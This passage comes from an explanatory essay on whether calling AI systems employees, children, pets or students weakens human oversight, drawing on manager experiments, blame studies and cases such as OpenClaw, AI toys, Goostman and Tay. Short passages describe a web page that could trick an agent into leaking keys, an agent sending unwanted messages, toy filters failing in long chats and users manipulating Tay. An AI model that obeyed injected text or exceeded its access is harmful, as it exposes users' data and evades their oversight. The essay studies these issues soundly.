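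The comparison also fits systems that keep learning after release. Berger and colleagues give the example of search engines, which use people's clicks to improve how they rank results. Users should still ask what such a system is learning, because clicks show which results attracted people, and an attractive result may be wrong.

Retraining is the least certain way for any one user's correction to improve a chatbot. The developer may not collect the correction, may not use it, or may release a new version that fixes that error and introduces others. A person who has used several versions may be right that the chatbot has improved, but this does not show that their own corrections caused the improvement, or that the version they are using will improve before the next release.

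Users can test whether a correction has lasted by starting a new session and giving the AI several similar tasks, including one where the correction should not apply. If the AI repeats the error, the user needs to keep checking for it or change the instructions the system receives every time. If it succeeds, the user has some reason to check for that type of error less often, but no reason to give the AI access to anything new.

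## Role labels, responsibility and how carefully people check

Users are more likely to test an AI after correcting it if they think testing is their job. A label such as "employee" or "student" suggests who is responsible for the system's work. In the best direct test of such labels, calling an AI an "employee" did not significantly affect how well managers caught its mistakes, on average. In firms that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers caught fewer mistakes when the AI had this label, although this result is less certain. "Employee" is not a childlike label, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effects of "child", "pet" or "student".

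### Identical documents, three supposed authors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues had 813 managers review up to five documents in 20 minutes. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents, all with planted errors. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) gives two examples of the errors. One job description required more than ten years' experience for an entry-level post, and one budget document projected lower costs although its own spreadsheet showed them rising.

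One group read that they had written the drafts with an AI tool. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, "your AI employee", who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same about Alex, a human employee.

Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors. With the "AI employee" label, the figure was 0.3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so a large average effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The "human employee" label also made no significant difference.

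Some managers had not taken in the label, which may have weakened its effect. Afterwards, about a quarter of the "AI tool" group could not correctly say who had drafted the documents.

The results differ for managers whose firms list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and the table compares these managers with the full sample. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their firms did this.

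| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Firms with AI on the chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Combined review score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Requests for another reviewer | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
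| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The first three rows measure what managers did. The last two come from a questionnaire in which managers divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

The "AI employee" label did not make managers significantly more willing to delegate to the AI. In the "AI tool" group, 43% favoured letting such an assistant make at least some decisions without human intervention. That share was 6 points higher in the "AI employee" group and 23 points higher in the "human employee" group.

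### Why summaries give different percentages

Wiles and colleagues' main measure combines recall, the share of errors that a manager catches, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors:

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain ten errors, and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly. Recall is 40%, precision is 67% and *F1* is 0.50. Flagging every sentence would catch all the errors, but the false alarms would keep *F1* low.

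In their March 2026 draft, the researchers describe the effect in firms with AI on the org chart as a 16% fall in error catching. That percentage comes from the combined score, which fell by 0.069 from 0.44, but the share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where the other three authors work, gives the figure as 18% in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarise articles in the Harvard Business Review and the Wall Street Journal. The March draft contains no 18% effect. Heil gives 17% in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, so the authors may have revised their calculations between versions.

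A difference of a point or two hardly matters for an estimate this uncertain. It matters much more that neither BCG summary mentions that the 18% comes from a subgroup or that the full sample showed no significant effect. A reader would assume that the label made managers in general less careful. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), gives the same impression. She also writes that participants who were assigned an AI employee worried 7% more about their jobs, but the experiment found no effect on job worries. State of Brand links the 7% to managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate, which is a correlation. Krass's article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does report that the overall differences were insignificant.

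### How far to trust the subgroup

Researchers who find no overall effect can usually find one in some subgroup if they try enough. Three things make this subgroup result more credible than most. Managers answered the question about organisation charts about a week before the experiment, so the labels can't have influenced their answers. The researchers had a sensible reason for the split, because "AI employee" may sound like empty talk in a firm that has no AI employees. They also did not find the same pattern when they divided the managers by daily AI use, company size or whether they worked in technology.

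But the subgroup is small. It had about 190 managers, or just over 60 per label, if its share was the same as in the survey. The label's effect on the combined score was 0.084 lower in these firms than in the others, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or very large.

The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds: error detection, escalation or delegation, confidence in signing off, preferences about how firms should govern AI, and attitudes to adopting it. A simple correction for five tests would require a *p*-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. By that standard, the two kinds of firm differ significantly in requests for another reviewer (*p* ≈ 0.004), but not in the combined score (*p* ≈ 0.03) or the managers' own responsibility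 (*p* ≈ 0.06).

The public registration does not mention organisation charts or the division of responsibility. Wiles and colleagues describe responsibility as a pre-registered outcome, and it may be in the full analysis plan, which is not public. According to Heil, the split by organisation chart was not the main split they had registered. The sample size is not suspicious, since Bedard had expected about 790 people.

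Even a solid subgroup result would not show that adding an AI to the chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomise which firms had AI on the chart. Those firms were larger, and 51% of their managers said the organisation presents AI as a teammate, compared with 24% at other firms. Something about these workplaces other than the chart could therefore explain any effect of the label.

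The descriptions differed in the AI's history as well as its job title. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had only recently started using it, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. People may check a new system more closely than a familiar one, whatever its title. A cleaner test would give the AI the same history in both descriptions.

The subgroup result justifies repeating the experiment in firms that include AI on their organization charts, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many errors a job title will cause at a company.

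### Does a second reviewer make up for the first?

In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the effect with a spreadsheet. Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames themselves, she says, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. A manager in her study works at a firm where, Krass reports, people ask why an AI agent called Kevin made a mistake.

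On this account, managers ask for another reviewer because the work no longer feels like theirs. Heil reports that the researchers call this a "hot potato" effect. The evidence also allows a kinder reading, that managers often asked for help because they needed it. Nearly all managers wanted a second reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers attached a reward. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. In firms with AI on the organization chart, managers made the correct choice about 17 percentage points more often when the AI was labeled an "AI employee". They had also done a worse job of checking the work, so asking for help was often the right choice.

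Whether the extra reviews would repair the damage depends on the second reviewer. Let *r* be the share of errors that the manager catches, *q* the share of managers who ask for a review, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer catches. If managers who ask have missed as many errors as those who don't, the total share caught is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q* × *s*.

With the "AI tool" label, the first reviewer catches 37% of errors (*r*), and 50% of the errors they miss go to a second reviewer (*q*). With "AI employee", the figures are about 30% and 72%. If the second reviewer catches about 37% of the errors that reach them (*s*), roughly 49% of all errors are caught under either label. A second reviewer as good as the first was with the "AI tool" label would therefore make up for the weaker first check, but this would take more staff time.

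If the second reviewer also thinks of ALEX-3 as an employee and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to about 45%. The researchers did not observe any later review, so they can't say which case is more realistic. A firm could find out by planting a few errors and counting how many are left after the final sign-off.

### When the human takes more of the blame

Other experiments seem to contradict the idea that an AI colleague takes responsibility away from people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Participants were not told which member had caused the mistake.

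People gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI rather than a person. This was true even when they imagined being that human. In the first study, for example, they gave themselves 48 points alongside an AI and 41 alongside a person.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies compared an AI teammate with different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared it with a human teammate, who can take a full share of the blame, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared it with a tool, which can take almost none. People may blame an "AI employee" more than a tool but less than a human colleague.

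Nyilasy and colleagues also tested why the human gets more of the blame. People saw the AI as less autonomous, or less free to choose what it did, and this statistically accounted for the difference, while their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. The studies were not pre-registered. They also measured what people said about responsibility in an imagined case, so they don't show that people who feel responsible check more.

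### Why a childlike AI might escape blame

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and experience (feelings such as pain and fear). People thought a character would deserve more punishment for causing a death if they saw more agency in it, and they said harming it would pain them more if they saw more experience in it.

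Gray and Wegner argue in *Moral Typecasting* (2009) that people tend to see someone either as a person who does good or harm, or as a person it is done to, and find it hard to see both at once. People therefore put less blame on those they see as vulnerable. This fits court studies in which babyfaced defendants more easily escaped blame for deliberate acts.

Calling an AI a child or a pet may make people see it as vulnerable and low in agency, and so blame it less. Nyilasy and colleagues give a reason for caution, since they found that beliefs about an AI's mind did not explain blame in a workplace. But they explain blame by autonomy, which leads to the same prediction because small children and pets have little of it. Calling an AI a student should have a weaker effect, since people expect students to answer for their own work to some extent.

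Neither theory specifies whom people would blame instead. They could blame a guardian, who would then have more reason to check, or they could accept that mistakes happen and blame nobody.

The earlier illustration of when checking is worth the trouble can include this choice. Let *a* be the share of the loss for which the reviewer expects to answer. A reviewer who thinks only of their own interests checks when

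*a* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Low expectations of an AI are not enough on their own to keep someone checking its work. In that illustration, a check for honest errors cost $10 and was worth $20 once the AI was called a "student". If the reviewer expects to answer for 60% of the loss, the check is worth $12 to her and she does it. If she expects to answer for 40%, it is worth $8 and she skips it, although she still thinks the AI makes just as many mistakes.

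### Who is the parent?

The labels suggest different guardians with different duties. The predictions below for the three childlike labels are based on those everyday roles and have not been tested in experiments.

| Label | Who usually answers for a mistake | What this could do to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Child | The parent, although adults excuse many childish mistakes | Stronger if the user feels like the parent, weaker if the developer seems to be |
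| Pet | The owner | Tighter limits on access, but little checking of output |
| Student | Partly the student and partly the teacher | More checking of output, but less as the student seems to improve |

The weak point of the child label is that it leaves the user's role unclear. A company that buys an AI "child" might see the developer as the parent and itself as a babysitter, who watches the child but isn't responsible for how it turned out. The developer may expect the company to supervise the system, since only the company sees its daily work. Each could then assume that the other is checking.

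The label "pet" makes it clearer who is responsible, because whoever takes a pet home is its owner. The label "student" makes this clear only if the firm names the teacher.

The AI-employee experiment, however, is a reason not to expect too much from naming a supervisor. Managers were already ALEX-3's supervisors, since they read that it reported directly to them, yet those in firms with AI on the org chart caught fewer errors and took less responsibility. A childlike label might work better, because people don't expect a child to answer for its own work as an employee does. But if a manager can supervise an "employee" without feeling responsible for its mistakes, a person labeled the AI's "teacher" could probably do the same.

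The "AI employee" label also did not make managers significantly more willing to give feedback or coaching to improve the drafts. In the "AI tool" group, 84% were already willing, and the "human employee" label raised this by 8 points.

### What owners and parents owe

Comparing robots to animals is a version of the childlike comparison that keeps a person legally responsible. In *The New Breed* (2021), the robot ethicist Kate Darling argues that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. People have long used animals that act on their own and sometimes do damage, and legal systems have found ways to hold the owners responsible without treating the animals as wrongdoers.

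German law shows how the duties of owners and parents can differ. Under the Civil Code, someone who keeps a pet must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. If the animal serves the keeper's work, as a farm dog does, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care. Children under seven are not liable for the damage they do, but their parents are, unless they can show that they supervised the child properly or that the damage would have happened anyway.

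These rules give pet owners and parents different reasons to act. A pet owner who has to pay for harm regardless of how careful they were has a reason to prevent it, and perhaps not to keep a dangerous animal at all. A parent has a reason to supervise and to be able to prove it. If applied to AI, the pet owner's rule would encourage a firm to limit what an agent can do, and the parent's rule would encourage it to keep records of its checks.

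Parents' liability for harm their children cause varies by place. In most of the United States, parents are not liable merely for being parents. The victim usually has to show that the parents supervised the child carelessly, or rely on a state law that covers deliberate damage up to a limited sum. When a firm calls itself an AI's "parent", it therefore leaves largely unclear who will pay for harm the AI causes.

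These rules cover real animals and children, and calling software a puppy doesn't make anyone liable for it. But a firm can adopt the practice of naming the responsible person before anything goes wrong. In the HCAMag interview, Wiles similarly advises that a person should own every agent and be held responsible if it does something wrong. An office could introduce an AI as "a trainee whose work Dana approves", and require Dana's approval before anything is sent out. This requirement matters more than the word "trainee", because Dana can't delegate her approval to the AI.

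When duties are that explicit, even the "employee" comparison may be useful. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees by giving them defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while humans remain responsible for oversight. This seems to contradict BCG's advice, but a firm can adopt these controls without giving the agent a name or a place on the organization chart.

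### A parallel from cars

Names can also change how much supervision people think a machine needs. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems. The researchers told drivers only the systems' names, not the makes of car. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist" and "ProPILOT Assist", the figure was 33% or less. All five systems required the driver to keep watching the road.

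Tesla's Autopilot was already famous, so some drivers may have been thinking of news stories or advertisements rather than the name. The survey also measured what drivers believed was safe and did not observe where they looked.

In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced the same driving system to different people under two invented names, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist", so that participants would not already know the name. People in the "AutonoDrive" group were more likely to overestimate the system's abilities and more willing to do something distracting while using it. But their introduction emphasised those abilities, while the other group's emphasised the system's limits, so the name was not the only difference between the groups.

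"Autopilot" and "AutonoDrive" exaggerate a system's ability, whereas a childlike label usually understates it. If understating ability has the opposite effect, "learner" should make people more watchful, as an L-plate does for other drivers in Britain. But drivers have an incentive to watch that office workers lack, because a missed mistake could injure them. Someone who reviews an AI's invoices may never meet the person who loses money when a mistake gets through.

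### The missing experiment

Repeating Wiles and colleagues' experiment with the labels "student", "child" and "pet" as well as "AI tool" would settle most of this. Every version should give the system the same history and accuracy, and state who asked for the drafts, so that only the label differs. Researchers could also tell half of each group that they will personally answer for any remaining errors. This would show whether a childlike label weakens oversight by itself or only when nobody is clearly responsible.

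A replication would need to be fairly large. With about 240 people per label, as in the original, researchers can reliably detect a change of five or six percentage points in the share of errors caught. Detecting a change half that size takes about four times as many people. Recruiting only managers whose firms list AI agents on their organization charts would test the subgroup result directly, rather than searching for it afterwards.

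Planted errors in documents would still test only whether managers catch honest mistakes. To test whether managers also presume the AI is harmless, the researchers could add an activity log showing that the AI opened a salary file it didn't need, and a request from the AI for permission to make payments. They could then count how many managers notice the file and how many grant the request. If the "student" group finds more spelling mistakes but also grants the payment request more often, it is being more careful about minor errors but less careful about more serious risks.

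## Cases in which apparent innocence may have lowered scrutiny

Nobody has run that experiment, but there are cases in which people admitted, believed or bought a machine that looked innocent. In the clearest case, a field experiment with a comparison group, Harvard students who were alone were four times as likely to let a robot into their dormitory if it was delivering cookies. The other cases are a chatbot posing as a boy, an AI agent that Chinese users spoke of "raising", and cuddly toys. These have no comparison group, and other explanations, such as convenience, weak default settings and missing rules, fit them at least as well.

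### A robot with a box of cookies

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether students would let an unknown robot into two locked dormitories. Residents needed a card to enter, and signs at the doors told them not to let strangers follow them in. Less than a week before the test, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

A hidden operator drove a plain wheeled robot up to a door and typed what it said. When someone approached, the robot asked, "Hello! Would you let me in?" In a second version, the robot also said it was making a delivery, and it carried a large box of cookies in a transparent case with the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company. The researchers assigned passers-by to the versions at random and recorded whether they held the door open.

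| Who approached | Let the plain robot in | Let the cookie robot in |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own were much more likely to let the robot in when it carried cookies. The samples are small, but a rough calculation puts the true difference between about 30 and 85 percentage points. The researchers switched dormitories partway through because word was spreading, and the results held when they used only the data from the first dormitory. Groups usually let the robot in whatever it was carrying.

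This is better evidence on oversight than most of the studies of robots and chatbots because it records whether people gave access. After the encounter, participants also rated their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. People on their own gave nearly the same average rating after meeting the plain robot (3.10) as after meeting the cookie robot (3.06), although they had let the cookie robot in four times as often. The question was about autonomous systems in general, so it may have been too broad to capture what they thought of this robot. But a researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the cookies made no difference.

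People may have let the cookie robot in because it had a reason to be there, rather than because it seemed innocent. People who met the plain robot called the situation "weird" and said they couldn't tell what it was there to do, whereas almost everyone who met the cookie robot thought it was delivering cookies. Booth and colleagues attribute the difference to apparent legitimacy. A less innocent-looking robot that carried a toolbox and said it had come to fix the boiler might have done just as well. People may also have wanted a neighbour to get the cookies. The cookie robot was not childlike, so to test a childlike framing, researchers would have to give the robot a babyish face or voice and keep its reason for entering the same.

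Fear didn't reliably keep the robot out either. In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had guards and staff. Some may have mentioned the bomb only as a passing thought in the interview afterwards. Others were enjoying the novelty, and one woman said she had let the robot in purely to share the video on Snapchat. People can give a machine access without presuming it is harmless.

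Only one person, a member of a group, asked the robot about access: "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request and the group let it in. According to Harvard's engineering school, Booth was troubled that nobody else had considered whether the robot was authorised. The cookies showed what the robot was for, but not who had given it permission. Office staff could make the same mistake with an AI agent that asks for the payroll file "to prepare the holiday party" if they judge the request by how nice its purpose sounds and don't check who approved it.

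The experiment also had no human visitor for comparison. Booth and colleagues mention a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People hold doors for each other out of politeness, so a student with a box of cookies might have got in more often than the robot.

### A boy who couldn't be expected to know

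In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, and the judge's only task is to scrutinize the replies and try to tell which partner is a machine. Three programmers began work on the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. His age was supposed to excuse gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality was supposed to excuse mistakes in his English.

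In June 2014, at a contest held 60 years after Alan Turing's death, 33% of the judges took a chatbot for a human, up from 29% for the same chatbot at an event two years earlier. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed the Turing test.

The persona worked, if it did, by making mistakes less informative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how. After a mistake, a judge should multiply the odds that the partner is a machine by

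*P*(mistake if machine) / *P*(mistake if human).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot gets 50% of general knowledge questions wrong and an adult native speaker gets 5% wrong. If the partner claims to be an adult native speaker, one wrong answer multiplies the odds that it is a machine by 10, so a judge who started at even odds should be 91% sure that it is one. But a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language might get 40% wrong. If the partner claims to be that boy, the same answer multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the judge should be 56% sure. After three wrong answers, the odds that the partner is a machine are 1,000 to 1 if it claims to be the adult, but only about 2 to 1 if it claims to be the boy.

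So a careful judge could be fooled without feeling any affection for the boy. This differs from the effect in the studies of cute faces, and it could affect people who supervise AI systems. If someone tampers with an agent's instructions, its first odd action may be the only warning. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a competent professional would find the action strange, while one who thinks of it as a student might correct the action and move on.

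Critics made several objections to Warwick's announcement. They complained that the persona, with its jokes and changes of subject, had distracted the judges from the chatbot's lack of understanding. The conversations lasted only five minutes. The 30% pass mark came from Turing's prediction of how well computers would do by about 2000, which he had not offered as a definition of thinking. Other chatbots had also fooled judges at similar events. Ten of the 30 judges chose "human", so one fewer vote would have left the chatbot at 30%, not above it.

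Goostman illustrates how a childlike persona could weaken scrutiny, but it is poor evidence of how much it does. The contest does not show how many of those ten votes were due to the persona, because the organisers would have needed to enter the same program as an adult for comparison. The judges also had to decide what they were talking to, not whether to rely on it, and two thirds of them decided correctly.

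### "Raising lobsters"

The AI agent OpenClaw looks at first like a clear example of a pet framing that led people to give away too much access. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed the software, which acts on its user's computer to manage email, keep a calendar or check in for flights. Its logo is a red lobster. Fudan University says users affectionately call the agent "lobster" and playfully call training it "raising lobsters". The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) traces the phrase's viral spread in China to February 2026 and says it was shorthand for setting agents to work.

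Fudan University puts OpenClaw downloads at 1.5 million a week worldwide. In China, tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks sold in a month, and the Mac Mini computer was temporarily out of stock in some cities, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax launched compatible tools, Tom's Hardware reports.

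Many users also left their agents poorly protected. On 5 February, China's industry ministry warned that some installations, under default or improper settings, were highly susceptible to attacks and leaks, Global Times reports. StratNews Global adds that the ministry had found people running the agent with inadequate security settings but was not banning it. On 10 March, the national cyber emergency team also warned that the agent had fairly high system privileges, including access to local files and permission to install extensions, and that its default security was "extremely fragile", according to China Daily. The dangers Fong lists in *AI agent OpenClaw sparks security alarm in China* include that a malicious web page could trick the agent into leaking the user's system keys, and that the agent could delete things after misunderstanding an instruction.

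Three days later, an information security centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. According to China Daily's summary of official guidelines, individuals should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, not on their everyday work computer.

The pet-like phrase thus coincided with broad access and weak oversight. But all these warnings attribute the danger to the agent's privileges, its default settings and the hostile material it may read, not to the phrase. There seems to be no study of whether people who spoke of "raising" their agent gave it more access than people who didn't.

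Other explanations don't depend on the nickname. An agent can't manage someone's email without access to it, so anyone who wanted the advertised benefits had to grant a good deal of access. One-click installation let people start without understanding what they had agreed to. People who kept the default settings would have been equally exposed whatever they called the software. Influencers were also telling their followers that agents would replace ordinary apps, which gave people a reason to hurry.

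The timing also gives little support to the pet explanation. The ministry had found badly configured installations by the start of February, before the phrase became widespread if it spread during that month. The nickname may have encouraged later users, or it may have spread because so many people had installed the agent.

It isn't clear that "raising lobsters" made the agent seem innocent. The Chinese verb for "raise" also covers farming animals, and a lobster has claws and lacks babyish features. China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026) uses the comparison to warn against giving agents excessive permissions. Users also compared the agent to an employee. Global Voices quotes the blogger Yuan Guoxing, who mocked people for thinking that installing a "lobster" was like hiring someone to work for them around the clock, when they would in fact spend a great deal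 of time adjusting it. People may have handed over their files because they expected a tireless worker, and may have started to talk about raising a pet only after they discovered how much attention it needed.

One user reported that an agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage, an incident The Online Citizen also describes. The user said that it "went rogue", a phrase most people would not use for something clumsy but innocent.

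The OpenClaw case therefore supports a claim about access but not one about framing. A company that offers one of the compatible tools could easily test the effect of framing by giving half of its new users an installation guide about "raising your lobster" and the other half a guide about "configuring your agent", with identical default settings. It could count the permissions each group grants and, after a month, check how many people in each group had looked at the activity log.

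### Unsafe conversation in cuddly toys

AI toys are made to look and sound childlike, with fur, round faces and small voices. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four AI toys, which were meant for children aged 3 to 12 according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. They included Curio's rocket Grok, the robot Miko 3 and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma. Kumma talked about matches, knives and sexual topics. Walker, in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, calls the bear "innocent-looking", and the contrast between its appearance and what it said was a large part of why the story spread.

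PIRG tested seven more toys in 2026. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny and GoLabs' AI Panda both talked about sex in explicit detail and helped testers find hazards around the home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed a year earlier, and the company had promised a rigorous review.

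The toys had safety filters, but PIRG wrote of its 2025 tests that these varied in effectiveness and could "break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The filters became less reliable as a conversation went on. A shop assistant or parent who asked a toy three questions could therefore have been satisfied with it and missed failures that might appear only after a child had talked to it for an hour.

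At least three kinds of company could have caught this before the toys went on sale, the first being the developers of the language models inside them. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) notes that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. But when PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", and only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to do with its models, Futurism reports. PIRG built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three platforms in under 15 minutes each, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

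Toy makers had more direct responsibility, and some sought outside advice. Curio told Education Week (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026) that it had worked with an organisation that takes part in a federal programme on children's online safety. This checks whether a toy follows good practice, which is not quite the same as testing it by asking it awkward questions for an hour.

Retailers were the last to act on AI toys. Amazon doesn't require advance approval for most products. It does for some, such as fire extinguishers and life jackets, but it added AI toys only in December 2026, after tests by PIRG and NBC News. To be approved, the toys now need content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to delete a child's data (TechSpot, *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*, 2026).

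None of this shows that a cute face persuaded anyone to skip a check. Model developers let almost any customer sign up with an email address and a credit card, and the marketplace listed most goods without approval. A plain grey speaker with the same software would have passed just as easily. The framing seems more likely to have a weaker effect, influencing which hazards people look for. NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025) notes that for decades the biggest dangers with toys were choking hazards and lead. Someone who thinks of a product as a toy may look for loose eyes and toxic paint, find none, and feel that they have checked it.

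The marketing of some toys also contradicted their stated age ranges. Many of the Amazon listings that campaigners found promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, describes cuddly toys labelled 13 and over whose advertisements are full of small children. A parent who judges such a toy by its appearance will think it safe for a toddler unless they also read the listing closely. This is the best sign in the toy cases that a childlike design misleads people about safety, although nobody recorded whether parents relied on the toy's appearance or the listing.

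### Did parents stop paying attention?

In a Common Sense Media survey, 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% weren't sure. In its own tests of three toys, the organisation judged 27% of the answers unsuitable for children. It concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents report.

The comparison is less damning than it looks. The 27% is a share of answers, many of them to questions that testers had designed to probe sensitive topics, while the 4% is a share of parents. If 27% of a toy's answers in ordinary play were unsuitable, and each answer were independent of the others, the chance of getting through just ten without a bad one would be

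0.73¹⁰ ≈ 4%.

Nearly every parent who listened for a few minutes would then have heard something. Either ordinary play is much tamer than the tests or most parents rarely listen, and probably both are true. The 33% of parents who weren't sure are better evidence about oversight, because they admit they don't know what the toy says. Even so, trust may not be the reason, since Common Sense Media found the parental controls confusing or incomplete, and one of the three toys provided no written transcripts.

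Parents did not generally presume that the toys were harmless, either. In the same survey, 74% were concerned that an AI toy might say something inappropriate, and 83% were concerned about data collection. Education Week reports that 49% had bought one or were considering it, so at least 23% must have been interested despite worrying about what the toy might say. Their worry did not necessarily lead them to supervise its use, just as the students who thought of a bomb still held the door.

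After the scandals, the toys' childlike nature attracted more scrutiny than the same technology gets elsewhere. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear within days of the first report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The maker temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, and in PIRG's 2026 tests the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. More than 150 organisations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. The campaign group Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that Amazon had removed many of them but kept AI companions for adults on sale. New York and California have banned sales from 2027. New York's law covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*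 (2026).

The obvious reason for the severe scrutiny of these toys is that their users are children, not that the toys look childlike. The toy cases can't show which explanation is right, because nearly every cuddly product on the market is for children. An office assistant with a panda's face would have the same charm but wouldn't attract campaigners.

### The "sweet kid" at Google

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to the company's language model LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. He came to believe that it was sentient. Canal Meio's *The Google engineer who thinks the company’s AI has come to life*, a copy of a Washington Post article, quotes him as saying that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a seven- or eight-year-old "that happens to know physics". He also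 called it a "sweet kid", according to Gizmodo's *What Exactly Was Google’s ‘AI Is Sentient’ Guy Actually Saying?*

Lemoine's childlike description of the system made it famous. He published transcripts of his conversations with it, Google put him on leave in June 2022 and later fired him, and journalists and researchers around the world spent weeks examining what the model had written. Google and other experts rejected the claim that it was sentient. The description made almost everybody who heard it more vigilant, so childlike descriptions do not always lower scrutiny.

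But the public reacted to the claim that a machine had feelings, and would surely have done the same if Lemoine had compared it to an old man instead of a child. The attention also went to whether LaMDA was conscious. Heavy scrutiny of that question can leave others unexamined, such as whether it gave harmful answers or what systems it could reach.

Lemoine's own behaviour is harder to classify. He started as a tester but later invited a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA, which, he told Wired in an interview that Fortune describes, "chose to retain his services". He seems to have gone from supervising LaMDA to taking its side, yet he kept looking for faults. In an interview that Fortune (2022) reported after his dismissal, he warned that the people building such systems were blind to the problems they pose, and blamed a lack of diversity among the engineers. Thinking of LaMDA as a child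 did not stop him from criticising how its makers were developing it.

### Tay and the wrong kind of attention

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to sound like a teenage girl, on Twitter. Users set out to make it say terrible things, and within a day it had posted so many racist and sexist messages that Microsoft took it offline. HackerNoon cites it as an example of how public input can give a chatbot highly undesirable characteristics.

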